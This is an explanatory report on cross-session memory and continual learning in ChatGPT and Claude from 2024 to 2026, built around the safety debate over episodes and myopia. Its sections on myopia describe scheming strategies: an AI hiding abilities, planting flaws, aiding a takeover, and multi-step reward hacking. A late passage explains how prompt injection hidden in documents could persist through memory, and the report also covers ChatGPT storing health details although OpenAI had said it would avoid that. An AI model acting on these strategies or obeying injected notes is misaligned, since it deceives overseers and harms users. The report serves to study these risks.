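# Persistent memory and continual learning in deployed AI assistants, 2024 to 2026

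## What an episode is, and how separate chats used to supply its end

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google are among the best known. Until 2024 most assistants kept nothing from one chat to the next, so a user who had explained her job or her allergies on Monday had to explain them again on Tuesday. Between 2024 and 2026 the large developers added memory across chats, user profiles, tasks that run between chats and agents that work for days. They also announced systems that go on learning after release.

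For most users these changes are a matter of convenience, but they also bear on an older argument in AI safety. Some researchers had seen short, separate stretches of behaviour as a protection. A chat that ends seems to be such a stretch, though this depends on which meaning of "episode" is used.

### Why a new chat started clean

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. To produce a reply, software feeds text into the model, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The *context window* is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. An assistant answering the tenth message in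 a conversation seems to remember the first nine only because the software has fed them in again.

A *session* is one chat or agent run, from opening to close, as the user sees it. In the older design, each new session started with only the developer's instructions in the context window. Tuesday's replies could not depend on Monday's chat, because its text was no longer in the input and it had not changed the model's weights. The *session boundary* is the point at which a session ends and its contents stop influencing the system.

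Even then, one chat could slowly affect later ones, because a developer can keep transcripts and train on them. *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, assumes that developers will keep sampling and scoring conversations after release and using them to update the model.

Behaviour can also change a good deal while the weights stay fixed. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the model from the harness, the surrounding software that assembles the context, stores notes, offers tools and decides when to stop. One method they review, Reflexion, keeps written feedback on a failed attempt and uses it in the next, which improves results without updating the weights. Assistants can use the same method on a user's behalf. *Cross-session memory* is stored text about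 past sessions that software inserts into later ones or searches during them. Some of it is *saved memories*, notes that the assistant writes during a chat and keeps in a list the user can edit. Some comes from *background synthesis*, a process that reads past chats and rewrites the assistant's stored information about the user. The result may be a *user profile*, a standing description that an assistant builds from chats or other data about that person. *Continual learning* means lasting improvement from experience after release, whether through stored memory or changes to the weights, so a claim about it is hard to interpret unless the speaker specifies which.

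### Two meanings of "episode"

The word comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model acts, receives a numerical score called reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats an episode as a stretch of interaction with a natural last step, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. In the simplest case the learner maximises the expected value of the return,

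$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The environment then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The safety arguments turn on the fact that this sum stops at $T$. *Credit assignment* is the rule by which training decides which earlier actions a reward reinforces, and in this tidy setting it never reaches back from one game into the game before.

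A chat has a last step, so a developer can treat it as one episode, score it when it closes and start the next from a blank context. In that sense, separate chats supplied an episode's end. But "episode" is only the label the developer chose, and Carlsmith warns against inferring too much from it in *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*.

His *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit the developer has chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is set by the training process. It runs from an action to the point after which the model could ignore all consequences without training directly punishing it. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivised episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the weights could have responded to anything later, but it may be much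 shorter. The term *training episode* refers to this second concept, the span of behaviour over which training adds up reward and credits actions for it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a marathon training plan on Monday, closes the chat, and opens a new one on Thursday. If the developer scores each chat as it closes, and Monday's score affects only the behaviour that produced Monday's replies, the two kinds of episode coincide. Now suppose the developer waits a week and adds a bonus to Monday's score if the user came back. Monday's chat still closes on Monday, and Thursday's still opens with an empty context. But training now rewards Monday's replies for bringing her back on Thursday, which they might do by leaving the plan half finished, so the incentivised episode has grown to a week. It can also be shorter than a chat, if the developer scores each reply separately and gives it no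 credit for what happens afterwards.

Carlsmith explains why people so easily confuse the two. Developers tend to pick units that end with a reward, that are separated by resets, or whose actions have no obvious way to affect the next unit's outcome. Chats without memory met the last condition well. Chats with cross-session memory meet it less well, but that doesn't settle whether the memory also creates incentives that span sessions.

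The incentivised episode is also not always easy to work out from the algorithm. Carlsmith describes a toy problem in which an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call a day an episode. Over ten days, constant selfishness earns 10 points and constant generosity earns 90. If training pushes the agent towards generosity, the day is not the real episode. David Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020. Under plain policy-gradient training, which reinforces the actions that scored well within the day, simple agents learned to take the point. Under Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's worth, some agents with certain settings cooperated almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored all reward from future days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent already in the habit of cooperating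 mostly acts on days after its predecessor cooperated, so the points it was given raise its estimate of what cooperating is worth.

Carlsmith admits that the definition has unclear boundaries. For example, a supervisor may reward an action today because she predicts that it will raise profits next year. Carlsmith excludes such predicted consequences and counts only those that have already happened when the update comes. One reader of the online version called the concept confused and thought this invalidated some of Carlsmith's conclusions about longer-term goals. His practical advice does not need a perfect definition. He suggests looking at how training gives out reward to learn what a system has an incentive to do.

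### Why short episodes appealed to safety researchers

A *myopic system* optimises only for what happens within its current episode. In many of the strategies that worry safety researchers, an AI behaves well, hides an ability or plants a flaw in some code in order to benefit later. A system indifferent to later episodes has no reason to prepare for them. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that adds 1 point in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next. A properly myopic agent should press it every time. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more reward later, which is one way to describe deception.

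*Scheming AIs* gives a more practical example. Suppose that no AI could seize power for at least six months, and that an AI pursues only the reward on its current episode, which is shorter than that. The AI would gain nothing by helping to prepare a takeover. If it had evidence that other AIs were planning one, it would have reason to tell humans, as long as doing so earned reward. It would also show its full ability on any task whose result humans can check, since holding back would only lower its reward.

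Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the intuition into a formal design. Their idealised agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Outside its exploratory episodes, at step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}$$

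which is the reward from now until the episode's last step and nothing after it. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens. By then the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards. Changing the outside world therefore cannot raise the total, and power out there is of no use to the agent. Cohen and colleagues say plainly that nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because the computation is far too large.

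BoMAI's beliefs about the world draw on the full history of earlier episodes, but its objective covers only the current one. An assistant with memory could likewise remember past episodes without optimising for future ones.

The case for myopia weakens as episodes lengthen, and Carlsmith thinks developers who want AIs to do long jobs may well train them on long episodes. Developers could also lengthen an old episode by accident if they go back and edit its reward. Even myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic system. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting coins for all time, since pursuing that goal may earn just as much reward in those ten minutes.

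*Non-myopia stories*, a post from 2023, describes six routes to such an outcome. In one, a developer trains 100 stamp-collecting AIs on daily rewards and updates their weights every 10 days. Every 50 days, the developer also replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. The ordinary updates favour short-sighted behaviour, while the copying favours whatever pays off across days. In another route, which needs no second layer of selection, a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract, and the model learns to make the same forecast and plan for user growth. The model acquires a long-term aim even though the episode is short and the reward arrives on time.

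*MONA* (2025) makes the more modest claim that short horizons remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, meaning plans that game the score over several steps, but do not guarantee its absence. An agent can still set up a hack by accident and then exploit it. *MONA* describes such accidents as far less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and treats the choice of horizon as a trade-off between performance and safety.

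These arguments are about training and the goals it produces, and ending a chat guarantees nothing about either. Separate chats did impose a practical limit, though, because even a system with long-term goals had no notes from earlier chats unless it had left some in a file or with a user.

### What can persist, and what can run without end

Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds. Interaction persistence carries a conversation from one turn to the next, and ordinary chatbots have long had it. Task persistence lets a job pause and resume. Episodic memory stores observations from earlier encounters. In the Generative Agents experiment, 25 simulated characters kept such records, drew reflections from them and planned their days. Skill persistence preserves procedures, as when Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built up a library of working code. Environmental persistence means that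 an agent's changes to the world remain, so an email is still sent even if the assistant forgets sending it. Authority persistence keeps credentials or permission valid after the original interaction.

One kind can exist without the others. A scheduled script, for example, may store a user's password and nothing else about her, and an assistant with a record of all her preferences may have no permission to act. Zhu and Cai regard lasting permission as a different order of risk from lasting memory, because an agent that can repeatedly alter live systems may encounter policies that have changed or people the original instructions didn't cover. They want such permission to come with renewal conditions, budget limits, audit records and a means of revoking it.

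How long a system works is separate from whether its task ends. Hugging Face's *Type of tasks*, a page from an online course, gives the usual distinction between episodic tasks, which have an end point, and continuing tasks, which do not. A *long-running agent* is an AI system that pursues one assignment through many actions over hours or days. If it spends three days moving a database, hands over the result and loses its working notes, it has completed a long episodic task. An assistant that starts up for one minute each morning, reads yesterday's notes, checks an inbox and writes new notes has a continuing task, even though each run is short. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a similar distinction. It gives less weight to the length of a run than to whether the system's state, and whatever drives it to continue or stop, carry over into the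 next run.

An agent that runs indefinitely can still plan over a limited period. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead, so it never starts a project that pays off only after more than N steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses *time horizon* in a different sense, to mean the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Zhu and Cai caution that this is a proxy for task difficulty, not a measure of how long an agent can safely run unattended.

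### Six questions for every product

Product names obscure most of these distinctions. "Memory" can mean a short list of notes or a search over years of conversation, and an "agent" may or may not stop. Readers can tell the cases apart by asking six questions.

1. What crosses the session boundary? It may be a few facts, whole transcripts, working files or a login.
2. Who writes it? The user can, the assistant can during a chat, and so can a background process that the user never sees at work.
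3. When does the system read it? Software can put stored text into every new session or search for it only when a request seems to call for it.
4. Can the system act unprompted? A *proactive feature* lets the assistant start work or send a message without a fresh request.
5. Do the weights change, or only the text around them?
6. What reset remains? A delete button may remove a note and leave untouched a summary that drew on it.

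When an assistant has no memory, the user must supply anything that carries over from one chat to the next by pasting it in, and the model reads it then. The assistant waits for the user to type, and closing the chat resets it. Its weights change only when the developer deploys a new version.

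## ChatGPT memory, from saved notes to background synthesis

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that could carry notes from one chat into the next. The company changed the design twice over the following two and a half years. In 2024, users could read every note in a list and delete any they disliked. By June 2026, a background process was rewriting ChatGPT's stored information about each user based on their past chats, and users could read a summary of the result.

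### Saved memories in 2024

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the post that announced the test, describes how ChatGPT could save a note when the user told it to remember something or when it picked up a detail by itself.

Suppose a parent tells ChatGPT that her toddler loves jellyfish. While answering, the model can also send a sentence about this to a small storage tool, called *bio* in users' data files. The software adds the sentence to a list attached to her account. When she later opens a new chat and asks for help with a birthday card, the software adds the note to the context window, and ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat, the example OpenAI gave.

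ChatGPT stored the list separately from the chats, so deleting Monday's chat left the note in place. To remove the note, the parent had to delete it in the settings or tell ChatGPT to forget it.

*Dreaming* (June 2026), OpenAI's history of the feature, dates the launch to April 2024. On 5 September 2024 OpenAI announced that memory was available on its Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. After feedback from the test, it had also added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT changed a memory and linked to the full list of memories.

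ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, to decide when to save a note. OpenAI later compared the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Notes also stayed on the list until somebody changed them, even when they were out of date. A note from February 2024 describing a child as a toddler, for example, would soon be wrong. According to an OpenAI help text quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, memories could also contradict one another, so a note about training for a marathon might remain after a later note made it untrue.

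### Who wrote the notes

OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small minority of saved memories fitted that description.

The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for finding paid research participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The participants obtained copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The researchers searched the files for the message that the bio tool returns after an update, and traced each one to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memory entries in the accounts of 65 of the 80 people. In conversations with at least one memory entry,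 about one user message in eleven led to an entry.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each update, the researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) followed a message with such a request. The study counts the other 96% as ChatGPT's own initiative. The true share of requested notes may be higher than 4%, because a keyword search will miss some requests, such as "from now on, give me metric units". The trigger words listed in the paper are also all in English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the search would have had to miss more than 900 requests for users to be responsible for half of the notes.

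OpenAI had told users in its February 2024 post that ChatGPT could write notes unasked, so doing so did not break the company's rules. The contents of the notes are harder to reconcile with that post. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry. It found personal data, as defined by the GDPR, in 28% of entries, and data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI had written that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing such details unless the user asked. These percentages are rough, because on a sample of 100 entries the two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time and the model agreed with them only 74% of the time.

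The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement between model and humans. About half of all entries (52%) recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or preference. One entry describes a fear of failure over big career decisions, and another describes feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

The accuracy of the notes depends on how it is measured. The paper's headline figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. That measure is loose, because it is the share of a note's words that also occur anywhere in the user's past messages or in earlier notes. When Dash and colleagues compared each note with only the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%. Their second check is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased,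 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded, but in other cases ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it stored the note that the user likes Nirvana.

The study covers the saved list. By 2025 that list held only part of what ChatGPT could carry between chats.

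### A profile drawn from past chats, 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. Subscribers to Plus and Pro, its paid plans for individuals, got the feature first. The company calls its form of background synthesis *dreaming*. ChatGPT can remember things without the user asking, even from a passing remark.

A month later, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) examined what the process had written about him in his post *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. He used a prompt shared by another user that told ChatGPT to print any text under four headings word for word. The first section described how he liked his answers, and the second covered the topics he had discussed. The third, "Helpful User Insights", gave his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and mentioned his fondness for pelicans.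 The last contained usage data, including the age of his account in weeks and the share of his chats that went to each model. It also labelled 25% of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and 7% as bad.

A model's printout of its own hidden instructions can contain errors or fabrications, so it isn't proof. But this one included the exact version of Willison's phone app, which a model would be unlikely to guess, and interests he recognised as his own.

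Several of the entries concerned chats from June to October 2024, months before the feature existed. When those chats ended, ChatGPT could keep information from them only as saved notes, but the new process later read the transcripts themselves.

Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats for passages relevant to each new request. An investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger suggested a simpler design, in which ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of past conversations, updates it often, and inserts it into the context window whenever the user starts a new chat. If so, the context includes the summary even when it is irrelevant to the request.

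Willison discovered this when he uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, it replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. The profile also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken. He had to start again when he realised that his old chats had revealed the town.

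He objected to losing control over what ChatGPT remembered. With the saved list, he could see exactly what it had recorded and remove whatever didn't help. The new summary had no such list, and it mixed his jokes with his work. He conceded that what it kept was well chosen. He found that he could either switch the feature off or archive individual chats he didn't want it to use. By October 2026 it was doubtful that archiving still worked, because OpenAI's main help page on the subject, *Memory in ChatGPT*, listed archived chats among the places a user must clear to remove a piece of information.

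From 3 June 2025, free users received a lighter version that drew on recent conversations. It offered what OpenAI called short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term understanding. OpenAI didn't explain how the lighter version worked. A year later, Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts were about to get memories recorded through dreaming for the first time.

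### How the 2026 system rewrites what it knows

OpenAI wrote that the first version of dreaming was never good enough to work alone, so it ran alongside the saved list. On 4 June 2026 the company began to release Dreaming V3, a rebuilt system that can work alone. Plus and Pro users in the United States got it first, with free users and other countries due in the following weeks. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, and it doubled memory capacity for paying users. The saved list remains available as a legacy option in the settings.

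The main difference is that the background process now revises old entries as time passes. OpenAI's example is a trip. Suppose a user asks about luggage in May 2026 and mentions that she is going to Singapore in July. After the chat, the process reads the transcript and records the trip as upcoming. Once the trip is over, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". When she asks in August for takeaway that is still open, the memory supplied with her request records the trip as past. In OpenAI's demonstration, a model with outdated memory recommended all-night restaurants in Singapore, while the new system listed places near the user's home in California.

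This solves a problem with the saved list, but it also means the process can change a statement about someone's life when she has said nothing new. In the example, the change is correct because she did travel. If she had cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the date alone would support the same edit, and OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the system would distinguish the two cases.

Memory can change an answer substantially. In another demonstration, a user asks for help planning a few free days after a work trip to Singapore and gives no preferences. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and food halls. With memory, it plans around wildlife photography and strong air conditioning, and advises against food halls on the first night because she dislikes cramped seating when she eats alone. OpenAI chose these examples to show the feature at its best.

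OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that in May 2026 ChatGPT became faster at searching past conversations for relevant context. For Plus and Pro users, it could also draw on saved files and a connected Gmail account, where those were available. According to the help page, ChatGPT looks for context only when that is likely to improve the answer. Since April 2026, it has also had a "fast answers" mode for common factual questions, which uses neither memory nor past chats.

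### What the summary page shows

The rebuilt system gives users a page called the memory summary, which describes topics such as their work, hobbies and travel in prose. A user can type a correction, highlight a passage to fix it, or tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. The page answers part of Willison's complaint, since he had needed a special prompt to see his profile.

But the page only summarises the memory, and OpenAI says it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources the page does not display individually. A second view, called Sources, can appear beneath a reply and list the chats, notes, files or emails that helped to personalise it, though it may not show every factor either. A user who finds nothing about her health on the summary page therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has no health information to draw on.

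The "Don't mention this again" control only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject, and does not delete the original chat, file or email.

### OpenAI's tests of its own memory

OpenAI set three aims for memory and built a test for each. The first is to carry useful context forward, and its test uses questions that require a fact about the user, such as which camera she owns. The second is to follow preferences and constraints. If a user has said she is vegetarian, the test checks whether ChatGPT's meal suggestions are vegetarian. The third is to stay current, and its test uses prompts whose right answer changes over time.

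Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, a report by a technology news site, gives the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

| Aim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

All three scores rose substantially, and the largest gain was in staying accurate over time, which the redesign was meant to improve. The new system still failed about one factual question in six and one time-sensitive question in four. The company ran these tests itself, on examples it constructed, and they concern the paid plans. The aims also barely address unwanted recall. A system could do well on all three and still put a Half Moon Bay sign behind a dog in an image if the user had never told it to leave the town out.

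OpenAI writes that in its recall test the model "is then rewarded" if it uses the right context, and this wording matters for the question of episodes. It may mean only that the model scores a point. But if OpenAI also trains on such examples, a fact supplied in one chat helps to earn a reward in another. How Carlsmith's distinction applies would then depend on whether training credits only the later answer or also reinforces whatever the system did earlier to obtain and store the fact, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

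### The six questions applied

| Question | Saved memories, 2024 | Chat history added, 2025 | Rebuilt memory, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary? | Short notes | Notes and a profile based on past chats | Synthesised memory, past chats and, on some plans, files and email |
| Who writes it? | The model during a chat, asked or unasked | The model and a background process | Mainly the background process, with corrections from the user |
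| When does the system read it? | In later chats | At the start of each new chat, by Willison's account | When it is likely to improve a reply |
| Can memory act unprompted? | No | No | No, but scheduled tasks can draw on past chats |
| Do the weights change? | Not in use | Not in use | Not in use |
| What reset remains? | Deleting notes, temporary chat | The same, plus a switch for chat history | Deleting every source, temporary chat, separate projects |

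In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that it may use the content people provide, including memories, to improve its models for everyone, so memories could also affect the models' weights. OpenAI repeated this on its help page in October 2026 for personal accounts with the "Improve the model for everyone" setting switched on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

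If OpenAI trains on the note about the jellyfish, the note could slightly alter a future model that everyone uses, and deleting it afterwards would not reverse that. OpenAI says only that it "may" train on memories, and doesn't state how many it uses or in what form.

### The resets that remain

The closest thing to the old blank chat is *temporary chat*, which OpenAI offered from the start of the 2024 test. A temporary chat stayed out of the user's history, neither used nor created memories, and was not used for training. Since August 2026, users opening a temporary chat can let it read their existing memories, though it still creates none. They can also save it afterwards, which turns it into an ordinary chat that later ones may draw on. By default, a temporary chat still uses no memory, apart from limited safety information that OpenAI may use in rare, high-risk situations.

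Projects are folders for related chats. Willison had asked for memory that stayed inside a project, and OpenAI released it in August 2025 as "project-only memory". Chats in a project with this setting can refer to one another, but no information passes between them and the user's other chats. Since August 2026, users have been able to turn the setting on for most existing projects.

The newest addition, from 20 October 2026, lets users lock a chat behind a PIN. ChatGPT can use regular memory in a locked chat, but it doesn't use new messages there to personalise other chats. Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it, and if the user later unlocks it permanently, ChatGPT may use the entire conversation for regular memory.

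Deleting a single fact now takes more work. In 2024 the parent had to delete only one note, plus the chat if she also wanted the transcript gone. OpenAI now tells users to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps, and to remove the information wherever it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for another 30 days. A button deletes everything shown in the summary and turns memory off, but it does not delete past chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

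## Claude memory, from search on request to one memory across products

Anthropic gave Claude its first memory feature in August 2025, eighteen months after OpenAI's first test, and it was much more limited than the one OpenAI had tested. Claude could search a user's old chats when asked, but otherwise each chat still started with no memory of earlier ones. A year later, Claude was writing notes about its users during their chats, and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for multi-step office work, was using the same notes.

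### Search on request

VentureBeat reported that the feature went first to the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Max is a paid plan for individuals, like Pro, and the other two are for organisations. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan said that this was not persistent memory. He said Claude would search only when told to and would not build a user profile.

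Suppose a user spends Monday fixing a spreadsheet with Claude and opens a new chat on Thursday. The new chat's context window contains nothing from Monday. If she writes "let's continue with the spreadsheet", Claude calls a search tool, and the software adds passages from Monday's transcript to the context window. If she asks for a soup recipe instead, Monday's chat doesn't affect the answer.

Willison looked into the design in September 2025, following up an analysis by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products. Willison got Claude to list its tools and found one that searched past conversations for relevant text and another that fetched the most recent chats. Both used the original transcripts rather than AI-written summaries. Each search appeared in the chat as a visible step, so he could see when Claude was using his history, which he couldn't do with ChatGPT's automatic profile.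 He also wanted new chats to start empty because he opens one to get rid of bad context when a model gets stuck on a bug.

### A standing summary

Search was Claude's only form of memory for about a month. On 11 September 2025 Anthropic announced automatic memory for organisations in *Bringing memory to teams*. A background process summarised each user's chats, combined the summaries into one text every 24 hours, and supplied that text to every new chat outside a project. Donegan's assurance that Claude would not build a profile was about the search feature and no longer held for customers who switched on automatic memory.

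Willison noticed that the new feature looked much more like OpenAI's, but he was glad that users could read and edit the summary in their settings. OpenAI did not offer this for its own background profile until June 2026. Anthropic designed the summary to focus on work, such as a team's processes and its clients' needs, and extended it to individual subscribers in October 2025 after safety testing. Free users got it on 2 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

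| Plan | Automatic memory arrived | Default in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 11 September 2025 | On in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, off in older ones |
| Enterprise | 18 September 2025 | As for Team |
| Max | 23 October 2025 | On |
| Pro | Over two weeks from 23 October 2025 | On |
| Free | 2 March 2026 | On |

Claude's memory went from opt-in to on by default. In October 2025 subscribers had to turn it on, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025), and VentureBeat had presented that choice as a contrast with ChatGPT and Gemini. After Anthropic extended memory to free users, Syracuse University told its users that both search and automatic memory were on by default. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing memory as on by default for all individual plans, including for people who had never opened the settings.

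Until November 2025, users had to start a new chat when a conversation reached the limit of the context window. Since then, Claude has summarised the earlier messages when a chat nears the limit, so most chats can continue indefinitely.

### Projects as a partial boundary

Claude has projects too, each with its own files and instructions. From September 2025 each project also had its own memory, and the general summary left out project chats. Anthropic called this separation a "safety guardrail" that kept sensitive conversations contained.

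A consultant might keep one project for each client. If she mentions in client A's project that A plans to close an office, Claude can use that in other chats in the same project, but not in client B's project or in an ordinary chat about her holiday. Claude now keeps information separate by project instead of by chat. This separation works only if she files her chats correctly. If she mentions the closure in an ordinary chat, it goes into her general memory.

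Anthropic no longer keeps project memory fully separate by default. At the end of August 2026, its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still described each project's memory as separate. According to the version online by 22 November, Claude uses the consultant's general memory inside a project and can use notes saved in the project in her ordinary chats. It still doesn't read one project's memory while working in another. To restore full separation, she must turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

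Search is still separated by project. A search inside a project covers only that project's chats, and a search from outside covers only chats that belong to no project. The full conversation about the closure therefore stays in project A, but a note about it can be used outside the project. The published rules also seem to allow information about the closure to reach client B indirectly. If Claude mentions the closure in an ordinary chat and saves a new note there, the note becomes part of the general memory, which is available in project B.

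### From a daily summary to topic files

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with short files sorted by topic, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. If a user mentions that her deadline has moved to September, Claude can use the new date in her next chat. Under the old system, the change could take up to a day to enter Claude's memory unless she told Claude to remember it.

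Anthropic's files are closer to ChatGPT's saved memories of 2024 than to the background process that had largely replaced those memories a month earlier. Anthropic also makes a stronger promise about what users can inspect. OpenAI warns that its summary page may leave things out, whereas Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers.

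One drawback of the change is that deleting a chat no longer removes its contents from memory. In the old design, the next update removed a deleted chat's contents from the summary. Now, if a user deletes the chat in which she mentioned a job offer, the note about the offer stays in its topic file until she deletes the note as well.

By default, Claude does not save notes about sensitive subjects such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. A user can lift this restriction, for example so that Claude remembers a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such a note, and removes these notes if the user changes their mind. Claude will not save some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

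The announcement gives no figure for how often Claude saves sensitive material by mistake. This matters because Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT stored health details even though OpenAI had tried to steer it away from them. The restriction applies only to memory. Chat search, available on paid plans, reads the transcripts themselves, so Claude could find the allergy in an old chat even without a note about it. Anthropic makes an exception for chats in which Claude has used a bank account linked through its Personal Finance feature. Claude should neither save notes from those chats nor search them later.

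### What the merger with Cowork removed

Cowork appeared as a research preview in January 2026. It ran on the user's computer and could read and edit files in folders the user chose. Age of Product's *Claude Ecosystem Quick Reference Card* (2026), a course handout from April, notes that Cowork had memory only within its own projects, not in standalone sessions. A user who had spent months telling Claude about her job in chat still had to explain it again to Cowork. In July Anthropic began offering Cowork in the cloud, where it could keep working after the user closed their laptop.

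On 25 August 2026 Anthropic joined the two memories. In its example, a user plans a conference in chat and then asks Cowork for a budget, and Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers' names.

This saves her a briefing, but it also means a wrong note can do damage in more ways. Say she suggested 80 guests in chat and later settled on 50 in a phone call. If Claude uses the old number in a chat reply, she can correct it immediately, but Cowork may put it into a dozen cells of a spreadsheet that she forwards without checking. If she has let Claude send email for her, it could also send the old number directly to the hotel. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reports that Claude had gained the ability to send messages in Gmail and manage files in Google Drive only about a week earlier. The merger therefore lets notes from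 casual conversation guide a system that may have the kind of lasting permission to act that worried Zhu and Cai.

Information also flows back from Cowork to chat, and some of what Cowork reads comes from other people. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, hoping a model will follow them, which is called prompt injection. In a passage from October 2025 that Willison quotes, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that memory makes this worse because the attack persists along with the system's state. Without memory, a poisoned document can affect only the session that reads it, but shared memory could let it affect later chats if Claude saved the hidden instruction as a note. The risk therefore depends largely on how reliably Claude refuses to save such instructions. Anthropic says that it applies safeguards to memory and tests it.

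Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer still don't use the shared memory. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, doesn't use it either (The Next Web, *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*). Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels, has its own memory, which according to Quartz (2026) builds up from the conversations there.

It has become harder for users to tell when Claude is only talking and when it is acting. On 16 September 2026 Anthropic began to make Cowork's abilities available in every conversation on the Pro and Max plans, so those users no longer choose between a chat and a task. In October it added Claude Duet, a proactive agent in research preview, which also reads and writes the shared memory.

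### Ways to start clean

An incognito chat neither uses memory nor adds to it, and it does not appear in the chat history. It is the closest option to how Claude originally worked, when every chat started without memory of earlier ones. It is not necessarily private, because Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days and the owners of an organisation's account can export it.

A user can also switch memory off for a single chat or task, but only before sending the first message. Claude then saves no notes from the chat, but the transcript stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it later by searching. A user who wants nothing to carry over needs an incognito chat.

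A user can pause memory for her whole account, which keeps the existing notes but stops Claude from using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything, including project memories. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that if an organisation's owner turned memory off, every member's notes would be deleted. By November, Claude kept the notes and could use them again if the owner turned memory back on. While memory was off, members could neither see nor delete their notes in their settings.

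### Memory for developers' agents

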